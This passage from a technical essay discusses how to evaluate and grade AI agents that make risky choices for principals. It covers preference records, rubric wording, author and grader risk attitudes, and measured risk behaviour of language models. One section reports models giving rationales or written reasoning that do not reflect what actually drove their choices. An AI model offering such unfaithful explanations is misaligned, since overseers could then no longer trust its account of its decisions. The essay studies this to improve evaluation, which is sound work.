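An agent whose choice stays the same down the middle column is ignoring the record, and so is a grader whose credit for C stays the same down the last column. The fourth row tests whether the agent treats the reserve as a limit, because option B could lose 200. The fifth row changes something that should have no effect. The evaluator should run every row several times, since models can give different answers to the same prompt.

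The fifth row matters because, in *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025), models' scores of investors' risk appetite changed with details that should not have mattered, such as country and gender. GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles.

Models can also react too little. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini took about the same amount of risk when the environment became more dangerous or its resources ran low, while some other models became more cautious. Gemini would look consistent across several decisions but fail the fourth row of the table.

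Telling a model to adopt a risk attitude can also affect choices where that attitude is irrelevant. *Engineering Simplicity* includes a matching procedure in which the best strategy is to rank the options honestly, whatever one's attitude to risk. Telling models to be risk-averse there raised the measure of poor play from 4.2% to about 18.8%.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They had models play users with a high or low appetite for risk and asked them about unrelated matters, such as the colour of a phone case. A case failed if switching the risk appetite changed the chance of picking a given colour by more than 15 percentage points. At most 3.6% of 477 test cases failed when the user's description also stated a colour preference, but 38% to 76% failed, depending on the model, when it stated that the user had no preference.

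The researchers then had the models choose between two funds with the same returns each time, and changed only the colour of the brochures. When the riskier fund had a vivid brochure and the stable one a muted brochure, switching from a cautious to a bold user raised the chance of choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points on average. With the colours swapped, the same switch raised it by 69.5 points, although the researchers had told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the colours were random. Three of the five models caused this gap, and the other two showed almost none. These were mid-sized open models playing a user, and an agent acting for a principal might behave differently. An evaluator can check for such effects by changing the order, names and layout of the options as well as the record.

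Irrelevant entries in a preference record can also do harm. In the same study, stating a preference for muted colours made some models less willing to take risks that the user wanted. Qwen3-32B's response to the risk description fell to 82% of its usual level. A preference record should therefore leave out anything irrelevant to the decisions it covers.

### Which parts of the record drive the choice

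With enough principals, an evaluator can estimate how much each fact about a principal influences an agent's decisions. Ross and Lo (2026, *One Size Fits None*) created 1,000 artificial investors with different characteristics, such as age, income, savings, debt and risk tolerance. They varied these almost independently, so rich investors were about as likely as poor ones to be old or risk-tolerant. Four OpenAI models then divided each investor's money among 20 products. For each type of product, Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the allocation from the investor's characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

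The investors' own rating of their risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. Age and investment timeline came a distant second, and income contributed very little. The detailed results for stocks and bonds show a wider spread:

| Model | Weight of risk rating for stocks | Weight of risk rating for bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
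| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |

The two larger GPT-5.4 models therefore relied on the rating less than the headline range suggests. Some decisions also depended mainly on other facts. For example, the models' choice of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the investor was saving for education.

An agent can reasonably give a stated risk attitude a large weight, since a principal who states one wants the agent to use it. Ross and Lo object that the models relied on a single, unreliable questionnaire answer and nearly ignored capacity for risk, including income, time horizon and ready cash, which financial advisers must also consider. They do not claim to know the right portfolio for any investor. An aggressive portfolio looks reasonable on its own for an investor who says they are aggressive, so the problem shows only when the advice stays the same after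 the investor's circumstances change.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat wealth as willingness to take risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answer a broker's risk questionnaire as various investors. The models followed assigned attitudes closely, averaging about 10 for "risk-averse", 20 for "risk-neutral" and 34 to 39 for "risk-seeking". But when the prompt mentioned only wealth, Gemini scored 8 for an investor with below-average wealth and 31 for one with above-average wealth, a gap almost as wide as the one between the risk-averse and risk-seeking investors. Some of the questions, such as which investments the person has owned, might reasonably depend on wealth, but a grader should still check that a larger reserve alone doesn't make an agent bolder when the record states an R. The study tested older models, and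 giving a cautious person's answers to a questionnaire is easier than making the decisions that person would make.

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) shows the difference between answering and choosing. The researchers gave two small open models 400 fictional people, described by age, job, interests and so on, and set three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the models labelled each person's attitude to risk. Llama called 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. In the second, the models split $10 between shares and government bonds as each person would. Llama put $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women.

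In the third task, the models chose between gambles and sure sums, and the researchers fitted a utility function to the choices. The differences between men and women almost disappeared, with a risk parameter for gains of 1.218 for the men and 1.219 for the women, where values above 1 mean risk-seeking. A model can therefore describe two people differently and then gamble almost identically for both. The first two tasks are also a weak test of fit, because the fictional people had no real risk attitudes to compare the answers with, and the models may have been repeating stereotypes about men and women.

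Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models to prefer statements that matched each person's attitude. This mostly changed choices about losses. For people described as cautious about both gains and losses, the trained Llama gave losses more weight than before, but still less than gains of the same size. It still sought risk on gains. In the version published later that year, Liu and colleagues also conclude that the training helps with losses. Llama's remaining mismatch is a reason for rubric authors to score how close the agent's choices come to the record, as the certainty-equivalent credit does, and not just whether they moved in the right direction.

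### When the agent gives no numbers

Agents often recommend an option without stating any chances or payoffs. If the case file contains them, steps 2 to 5 still work, because they need only the choice from the agent. Only step 6 is affected, since the grader can't tell what the agent believed. An evaluator who wants to know should ask for the agent's estimates before it chooses, because an agent asked afterwards can pick numbers that fit its choice.

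If the case file also omits the chances, the grader can calculate how likely success would have to be to justify the choice. With the same payoffs, option B is the best of the three if its chance of winning is above 98% at R = 100, 66% at R = 500 or 47% at R = 2,000. A grader who knows only that the project is "more likely than not" to succeed can accept B for the boldest of these principals and reject it for the most cautious. For the owner with an R of 500, the grader needs to check whether anything in the file supports a chance of about two in three.

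When a case has no payoffs either, the grader can still check whether the decision breaks a hard limit or picks a dominated option, and can compare the agent's words with the record. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses separate instructions for two such checks. In one, a model judges whether an assistant restated the user's preference with the same meaning, and in the other, whether the response goes against that preference. Separate checks matter because an agent can accurately restate "avoid any supplier without a safety certificate" and then recommend a supplier that has none.

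Another approach turns the principal's words into limits before the agent starts. *OpenPM* (2026), a test for AI portfolio managers, translates "conservative" into at most 5% of the money in any one company and at least 10% in cash, and "aggressive" into at most 25% in any one company. Code then enforces the limits. A language model translates free-form instructions such as "a cautious retiree", and if the instructions are unclear or contradictory, the system flags them and uses the "balanced" limits. The flag is useful, but the default replaces the principal's unclear attitude with the developer's, so a decision rubric should require sending the question back to the principal where possible.

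### A rationale that only repeats the preferences

An agent might write: "You told me your risk tolerance is $500,000 and that you can't lose more than $400,000, so I weighed the upside against your need for security and recommend option B." The rationale restates the record correctly and sounds considerate, and option B breaks no hard limit, but it is the wrong choice for this owner. A grader who reads the rationale first might pass the recommendation.

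Ren and colleagues found the same gap between what models state and what they choose. Two of their models correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, yet the brochure's colour still strongly affected which fund they chose. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews similar evidence on models' written step-by-step reasoning. In one example, a model miscalculates a side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 in a later step without mentioning the change, so following the written steps would give a different answer.

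Ross and Lo's experiment shows that a rationale can mislead by becoming more personal while the advice becomes less so. They ran each model with and without web search, and had two other models compare the rationales for 100 investors. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges found the rationale written with web search better tailored to the investor in 87% of comparisons. But across the 1,000 investors, web search made this model's portfolios more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical.

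People can also favor matching reasons over a matching decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants asked to pick an AI adviser more often chose one that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision than one that agreed with their decision for other reasons. The researchers suggest that people wanted to hear an alternative argued from their own values, which is sensible when seeking advice. But a grader with the same preference would reward an agent for citing the owner's values even when it chose the wrong contract.

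The grader should therefore score the choice before reading the rationale, then check whether the choice follows from the rationale's own figures. An agent that values C at 239 and B at 94 and still recommends B has contradicted itself. If the rationale contains no figures, the evaluator can test it by changing the fact it relies on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of models' behaviour this way. One model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's fame as the reason, but that explanation left out what was really driving the choice. If an agent writes that it chose A "because of your low risk tolerance", the evaluator can raise R to 2,000 and run the case again. If the agent still chooses A, the risk tolerance was not the reason, and the rationale should earn no points for mentioning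 it.

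## When authors or graders put in their own risk attitude

The checks in the last section compare a choice with the principal's record. But rubrics often contain items that have no basis in the record, and graders have to decide for themselves what some words mean. In both cases, the author's or grader's own attitude to risk can change the score, even when they act in good faith. For example, someone who would never risk losing 200 may believe that no sensible owner would.

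### How the author's attitude gets into a rubric

Some words favour one attitude to risk, as "prudent" did in the poor wording of the choice item. "Protects against the downside" also favours caution, while "decisive" and "makes the most of the opportunity" favour boldness. Even a neutral-sounding phrase such as "avoids unnecessary risk" depends on R. For an owner with an R of 100 (sums are still in thousands of dollars), the risk in option C is unnecessary, because the sure 200 of option A is worth more to them. For an owner with an R of 2,000, even the risk in option B is worth taking. A grader who doesn't look up R will apply their own idea of what is necessary.

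An author can also favour caution by leaving items out of a rubric. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for warning that B could lose 200 and 2 points for warning that C could pay only 50, but nothing for noting that A earns 150 less than B on average and 50 less than C. An agent that recommends A earns all four points by giving its reasons. An agent that recommends B for its higher average earns nothing for its main reason, and can score only by giving reasons against its own recommendation. In training, the agent will learn to talk mostly about losses, and it may also start to choose more cautiously. A reviewer who reads the items one at a time will find nothing wrong, because both warnings are accurate and relevant.

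Rubrics written by professionals can easily lean toward caution. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law tasks with rubrics that professionals wrote. Its finance criteria fall into seven categories, one of which covers describing financial and regulatory risks. No category covers the gains that a cautious answer gives up. Rubric authors could still reward an answer for mentioning those gains, for example under "supplemental insight", but the list includes no reminder to do so. Professionals often have good reason to disclose risks, so rubric authors should keep the criteria for risk disclosure and add matching ones for forgone gains.

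Authors may also add a loss cap that nobody asked for. The owner's record rules out contracts that could lose more than 400, the size of the reserve. An author who thinks 400 is far too much might add "and no contract should risk more than 100", which removes option B before the grader scores anything. For the owner with an R of 500, C is the best choice with or without the cap, so a trial run on this owner would not expose the problem. For an owner with an R of 2,000 and the same reserve, B is the best contract, and the cap removes it.

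A cap written as a percentage can hurt the first owner too. "Never risk more than a tenth of the best payoff" would still rule out B when all the payoffs are ten times smaller, even though B is then worth 32 to the owner and C only 25. The limits that the OpenPM test attaches to the word "conservative" are also percentage caps chosen by the developer.

### What the substitution costs

Suppose an author with an R of about 500 writes a rubric that gives full marks to option C for every principal. A principal with an R of 2,000 would pay about 28 per decision to have the right contract instead, and one with an R of 100 would pay about 17.5. The table also covers authors who always reward A or B.

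| Contract the author always rewards | Cost at R = 100 | Cost at R = 500 | Cost at R = 2,000 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 39 | 75 | 38 |
| B | 331 | 145 | 0 | 159 |
| C | 17.5 | 0 | 28 | 15 |

The author who prefers C does the least harm but is the hardest to catch, because C is a respectable choice for all three principals and few people would complain about it.

In a single evaluation, this mistake leads to one agent being misjudged, but in training it teaches the agent to repeat the mistake with every user. If 1,000 users face this choice and a third of them have each value of R, an agent trained to pick C costs them about $15 million in total, while an agent trained to pick B would cost them $159 million. Random grading errors largely cancel out over thousands of training examples, but these errors don't, because they all push the agent towards the same contract.

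### Guessing how much risk someone else would accept

An author without a record could try to imagine what the principal would accept. In three experiments, Hsee and Weber (1997, *A Fundamental Prediction Error*) found that people expected others to take more risk than they would themselves, for both gains and losses. Paying for accurate predictions did not remove the error, but it disappeared when the other person was vivid instead of abstract. A rubric author who knows the principal only as "the user" is predicting the choices of an abstract person.

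The four studies in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk* found a different pattern. People guessed correctly whether others would be cautious or bold, but they expected both groups to be closer to risk-neutral than they were. *Prediction Discrepancy in Risky Decision-Making* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that people expected others to be more cautious than they were about gains with a small chance, and bolder than they were about gains with a large chance. That fits the same pattern, since people tend to gamble on long shots and play safe when a gain is likely.

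Both errors would make an author underestimate how cautious a cautious principal is. An author who hears that an owner is "careful" might assume an R of 300 when the true value is 100, and so reward C when A is right.

However, Leuermann and Roth (2012), in *Does good advice come cheap?*, found an error that can go the other way. They gave ordinary people and financial professionals a photograph or some facts about a person and asked them to judge that person's risk attitude. The participants relied mainly on the person's self-rated risk attitude and gender, but they also used their own attitude as a reference point. On average, they thought themselves more willing to take risks than the person they judged. Part of the difference from Hsee and Weber's result may come from the photographs and facts, which made the other person less abstract.

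You therefore can't tell from an author's own R which way their rubric will lean, because a cautious author may assume that the principal is just as cautious or that everyone else is bolder.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Deciding which contract deserves full marks is closer to making a choice for another person than to predicting their choice. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Each study compared the choices people made for themselves with those they made for someone who had no say in the decision.

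Overall, the difference was almost exactly zero, at 0.009 standard deviations. It varied by subject, though:

| Type of decision | Difference when choosing for someone else, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Friendships and relationships | 0.55 bolder |
| Medical | 0.27 more cautious |
| Financial | 0.01, no clear difference |

People were also more cautious when choosing for others if the choice involved losses. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people follow social expectations, which may favour caution with someone's health and some risk-taking in their love life. If graders do the same, a rubric for medical agents could be too cautious even when its author is not.

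The zero difference for financial decisions doesn't show that people serve the other person, because someone who applied their own attitude to everyone else would also choose the same way for themselves and for others. To test that, a study would have to compare people's choices with what the other person wants. Almost all the financial studies also used two- or three-digit sums, far below the stakes in the three contracts.

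An average shift of zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports an experiment in which cautious people took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and bold people took less. They did not do this when choosing for a friend. Rubric authors who did the same for a principal they had never met would write a rubric more moderate than their own preferences, and the principal may not be moderate.

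Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* that people who learned the odds from experience were more cautious with others' gains than with their own. The difference disappeared when participants also had a description of the odds. This is another reason to put the odds in the case file instead of leaving graders to rely on their impression of similar cases.

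### Financial advisers and their clients

Financial advisers choose for others as a job. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) covers 5,920 Canadian advisers and their 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012. Which adviser a client had explained considerably more of the differences in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, financial knowledge and other measured characteristics combined. The adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted the client's.

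The adviser still mattered after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between clients that their data didn't capture. They checked this because clients might choose advisers who think as they do. An earlier version of the study, a 2014 working paper, reports that advisers directed clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' risk preferences and stage of life.

These advisers had the equivalent of a preference record, since the data included each client's risk tolerance, but it made little difference to the portfolios. A rubric author who records R and then writes items from habit would also be making little use of the record. The average adviser in the study had about 98 clients, while one rubric can shape an agent that serves millions of people.

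*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) found that most advisers invested their own money just as they advised their clients to, trading often, chasing past returns and buying expensive funds. Conflicts of interest therefore don't seem to be the main reason for this advice. Similarly, asking rubric authors to declare their interests would not catch an author who sincerely believes that their own level of risk is the right one.

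### Managers of the same company

People can also disagree about how much risk the same principal should take. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1968 study in which Carl Spetzler interviewed 36 executives of one large company. For each of 40 hypothetical investments, each executive gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend going ahead. Spetzler told them to answer for the company, given its current finances, and not to describe their usual decisions. He showed the chances on a two-coloured wheel because people interpret spoken percentages differently.

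One investment of $50 million would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so it breaks even on average at a 45% chance of success. Every executive required at least that chance, and some required as much as 95%. For an exponential utility function, requiring 95% implies a risk tolerance R of about $8.4 million, while accepting the break-even chance implies no caution. The executives had worked together for years and were answering for the same principal. They also disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Their answers were an average of 8 to 12 percentage points from the group's mean on the $3 million investments and 12 to 17 points on the $50 million ones.

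Spetzler concluded that without a stated policy, departments would apply different standards, and that many risky projects probably never reached senior management. If several of these executives wrote rubrics for a company's agents, each department's agent could learn a different risk attitude.

High agreement about a rubric doesn't rule out this problem. Akyürek and colleagues had experts who had not written the PRBench tasks review each criterion, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But they were judging whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. "Warns that option B could lose 200" would pass on all three counts for every principal, and so would a rubric made up entirely of such warnings. The 93.9% agreement therefore doesn't show that the criteria fit any particular principal.

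Agreement was lower when experts applied the criteria. Two experts graded the same model answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Akyürek and colleagues had asked authors to write objective, true-or-false criteria, so even careful wording leaves graders some room for judgement.

### Risk attitudes of models that could serve as graders

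A language model is often the grader, and recent tests suggest that models have risk attitudes. The broadest test is in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, including Clatterbuck. In their basic test, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed number of tokens. The researchers vary the guaranteed number to find the model's certainty equivalent, which is about 10 tokens if the model is risk-neutral.

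Recent models are mostly close to risk-neutral on such small bets, and older ones were more cautious. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure sums went up in whole tokens, so 9.49 is as close to neutral as the test can measure. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. The older models were also closer to neutral when the format made that calculation easy. A grader that does this might treat "makes a good choice" as "picks the highest average" and give option B full marks for every owner.

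Larger sums changed the behaviour of several models. The researchers offered 50–50 bets that paid either half or one and a half times an average sum, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows each model's discount, which is how far its certainty equivalent fell below the average. The last two columns are rough conversions for bets averaging $250,000, the same average as option C, assuming that the discount grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the stakes.

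| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Implied R at $250,000, in thousands | Contract this R favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 8% | 530 | C |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 240 | C |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 135 | C, almost tied with A |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Under 4% either way | Under 4% either way | At least 780 | C or B |

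These bets had even odds and no losses, so the last column is only a guess about how the models would treat the three contracts. Still, most of these models would probably favour C if nobody gave them an R, which would serve both the cautious and the bold owner badly.

No single R describes such a model. Claude Opus 5's discount implies an R of about $25 on the smallest bets and about $7.8 million on the largest, so a developer who measured the grader's R on small bets would learn almost nothing about how it judges large contracts.

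Some models were more cautious with a person's winnings than with their own. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the 20-token bet, telling nine models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to another AI system or to a human. Five models distinguished between recipients, and all five were more cautious for a human than for themselves:

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | Certainty equivalent for a human |
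|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

The other four, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no meaningful difference. Gemini became even more cautious when the tokens for a human were worth $10 each. A model that looks neutral in an abstract test may therefore be cautious when it grades decisions made for a client.

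Realistic detail also mattered. Across thirteen realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a fixed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. In the printed example, Opus worked out that the second fund had the higher average return but chose the first, because the pensions were fixed promises and the teachers could not easily recover from a shortfall. Many trustees would agree with that choice. The caution comes from the principal's circumstances, so a grader would be right to apply it if the record described those circumstances.

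Models also differ in how steady they are. Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four in the paper's stability table. Its certainty equivalent varied by 0.312 tokens between repeated runs, while no other model's varied by more than 0.034. One sentence in the paper calls Opus the most stable, but the table and the rest of the passage contradict it. Changing whether Opus saw the sure sums together or one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens on a bet averaging 10.

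The models' caution was also steadier when the bad outcome in a scenario triggered a stated consequence, such as the authorities seizing a bank. In those scenarios, rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the paper's adjusted scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue. Writing "a loss above 400 would close the business" in the record should therefore produce steadier grading than writing "care with large losses".

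Sun, Min and colleagues also gave their drone, triage and investment tasks to 100 people. The people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models fell within a narrow band of that range. The researchers suspect that training on feedback from many people averages their attitudes. A model grader that falls back on its own attitude is therefore most likely to misjudge principals near either end of the human range.

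### Criteria too vague to apply without a value judgement

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model applying a vague criterion has to supply its own values. They distinguish ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. A rubric author can resolve ambiguity by defining the word. "Risk", for example, could mean the size of the possible loss or the chance of losing anything. But defining "prudent" as "avoids large losses" still leaves the grader to decide whether a loss of 200 is large.

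The grader usually doesn't mention that it made this decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the result "normative smuggling", because the model presents its own standard to the user as if it followed directly from the rubric. A grader might write "Option B fails the prudence criterion" without mentioning that a different R would have reversed the verdict.

Agreement between graders doesn't solve the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe earlier work in which several judge models applied the rules that Anthropic wrote for its own models. In 85% of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what benefits humanity. Other researchers would tighten the rules until the disagreement disappears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that full agreement could be worse, because it would hide that reasonable people differ. With the three contracts, graders with an R of 150 and an R of 1,400 would both give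 C full marks, so their agreement would not be evidence of anything about the owner.

Their paper is an argument supported by examples, and it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Mikaelson and colleagues tested models as choosers, not as graders, and the human studies concern predictions, choices and portfolios. None of these studies measured how much a grader's or author's own risk attitude changes rubric scores.

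Researchers could test this directly by measuring the R of 50 graders and giving them all the same three answers, one choosing A, one B and one C, with equally good explanations. Half the graders would use an item that asks for a "prudent" choice, and the other half an item that refers to the principal's recorded R. If cautious graders favour A under the first item but not under the second, the first item's wording led them to apply their own risk attitude.

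### Replacing judgement words with values from the record

The simplest remedy is to word items in terms of the record, as the rubric template did. For example, "keeps losses manageable" becomes "cannot lose more than the recorded reserve". Code can then check the item without judgement, so the grader's risk attitude has no effect.

The author should also trace every number and limit in the rubric to an entry in the record. The cap of 400 comes from the owner's reserve, but a cap of 100 has no source, so the author should delete it or ask the owner about it. For every item that rewards naming a possible loss, the rubric should have one that rewards naming the gain the safer option gives up.

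Authors and graders will still have to use some judgement where the record doesn't cover something, such as the firm's reputation. The record can also contain the attitude of whoever wrote it. If an interviewer reacts with alarm when an owner accepts a large gamble, the owner may give a more cautious answer the next time, and the rubric will then reproduce that answer.

For the items that still need judgement, an evaluator can borrow a content moderation method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. The grader applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who wrote the policy. An evaluator could do the same by grading a case under "prudent", "careful with money" and "avoids unnecessary risk". If C passes under two of these and fails under the third, the author needs to ask the principal what they meant.

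A grader with a fixed risk attitude will pass this test even if that attitude is wrong for the principal. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent stayed the same across most rewordings of the prompt. The model could give B full marks under every paraphrase. The test that changes only the principal is better at catching such a grader.

### Measuring the author's and grader's own attitude

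An evaluator can also measure the risk attitudes of the human authors and model graders. Before the human authors see the record, they could choose between option B and a series of sure sums, once for themselves and once for a principal they know nothing about. A model grader can answer the same questions, with the options presented in several orders and a statement that the money belongs to a human client.

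The evaluator can then calculate which values of R the rubric implies, just as a grader can calculate which values would justify an agent's choices. Suppose the rubric gives its top score to A in the original case and to C when the payoffs are ten times smaller. Only an R between 13 and 131 fits both. If the owner's recorded R is 500 and the author's own R is 100, the rubric doesn't match the owner's risk attitude, and the author probably used their own.

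These measurements are noisy, since rubric authors probably answer no more consistently than the households in Bakshi and colleagues' survey. Evaluators also can't use an author's own R to correct the rubric automatically, because people who choose for others sometimes move towards the middle and sometimes don't. Knowing R is most useful for deciding what to check. If a grader's own R is 100, the evaluator should look closely at that grader's scores for principals who ought to take B or C.

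### More authors and the principal's own review

Another author can write a second rubric using only the record and the case. The evaluator then scores the same sample answers with both rubrics. If one gives the highest score to A and the other to C, at least one author has added something that isn't in the record or the case, and comparing the items will usually show what. Sometimes the original author was right to add it. For example, the owner may have mentioned in the interview that a bank loan falls due in June. That fact then belongs in the record, and the owner should approve it.

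Two authors with the same training, or two copies of one model, may add the same risk attitude. An evaluator can therefore look for authors whose measured attitudes differ, but averaging their scores doesn't produce the owner's attitude. Suppose three authors with an R of 100, 500 and 2,000 each give credit for the choice according to their own preferences. Their average credit is 0.62 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.85 for C. An agent trained on the average would pick C for everyone, whatever the record contains.

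Asking the authors to discuss the rubric until they agree has a similar problem. After his interviews, Spetzler brought the company's top executives together to negotiate a risk policy. They agreed to be risk-neutral for small investments, although only one of the seven had started out that way. For larger investments, the policy was also bolder than the average of their individual positions. When he interviewed middle managers again, their answers had moved towards the averages in his first report. A group's agreement may therefore reflect who argued most effectively, or what people believe their colleagues think. Varied authors are more useful for finding items they disagree about, which the evaluator can check against the record or take to the principal.

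The principal can also review a sample of verdicts. The evaluator might show the owner ten decisions with their scores, such as "the agent took contract A and earned 0.61 of the points", and ask whether each score seems fair. If the grader misjudges one decision in five, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of five has a 67% chance. The evaluator can improve on random sampling by picking cases where the author's R and the owner's R would favour different contracts.

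The owner should see these decisions before their results are known, and should give their view before reading the grader's reasons, because a confident explanation might persuade them. Some owners will defer to the rubric anyway, since it looks like the work of an expert. The evaluator can test for this by including a verdict that is deliberately wrong for the owner, such as full marks for option B when R is 500, and telling them afterwards. An owner who accepts that verdict may be deferring, or may be bolder than the record suggests. The evaluator can find out which by asking them again to choose between B and a sure 100.
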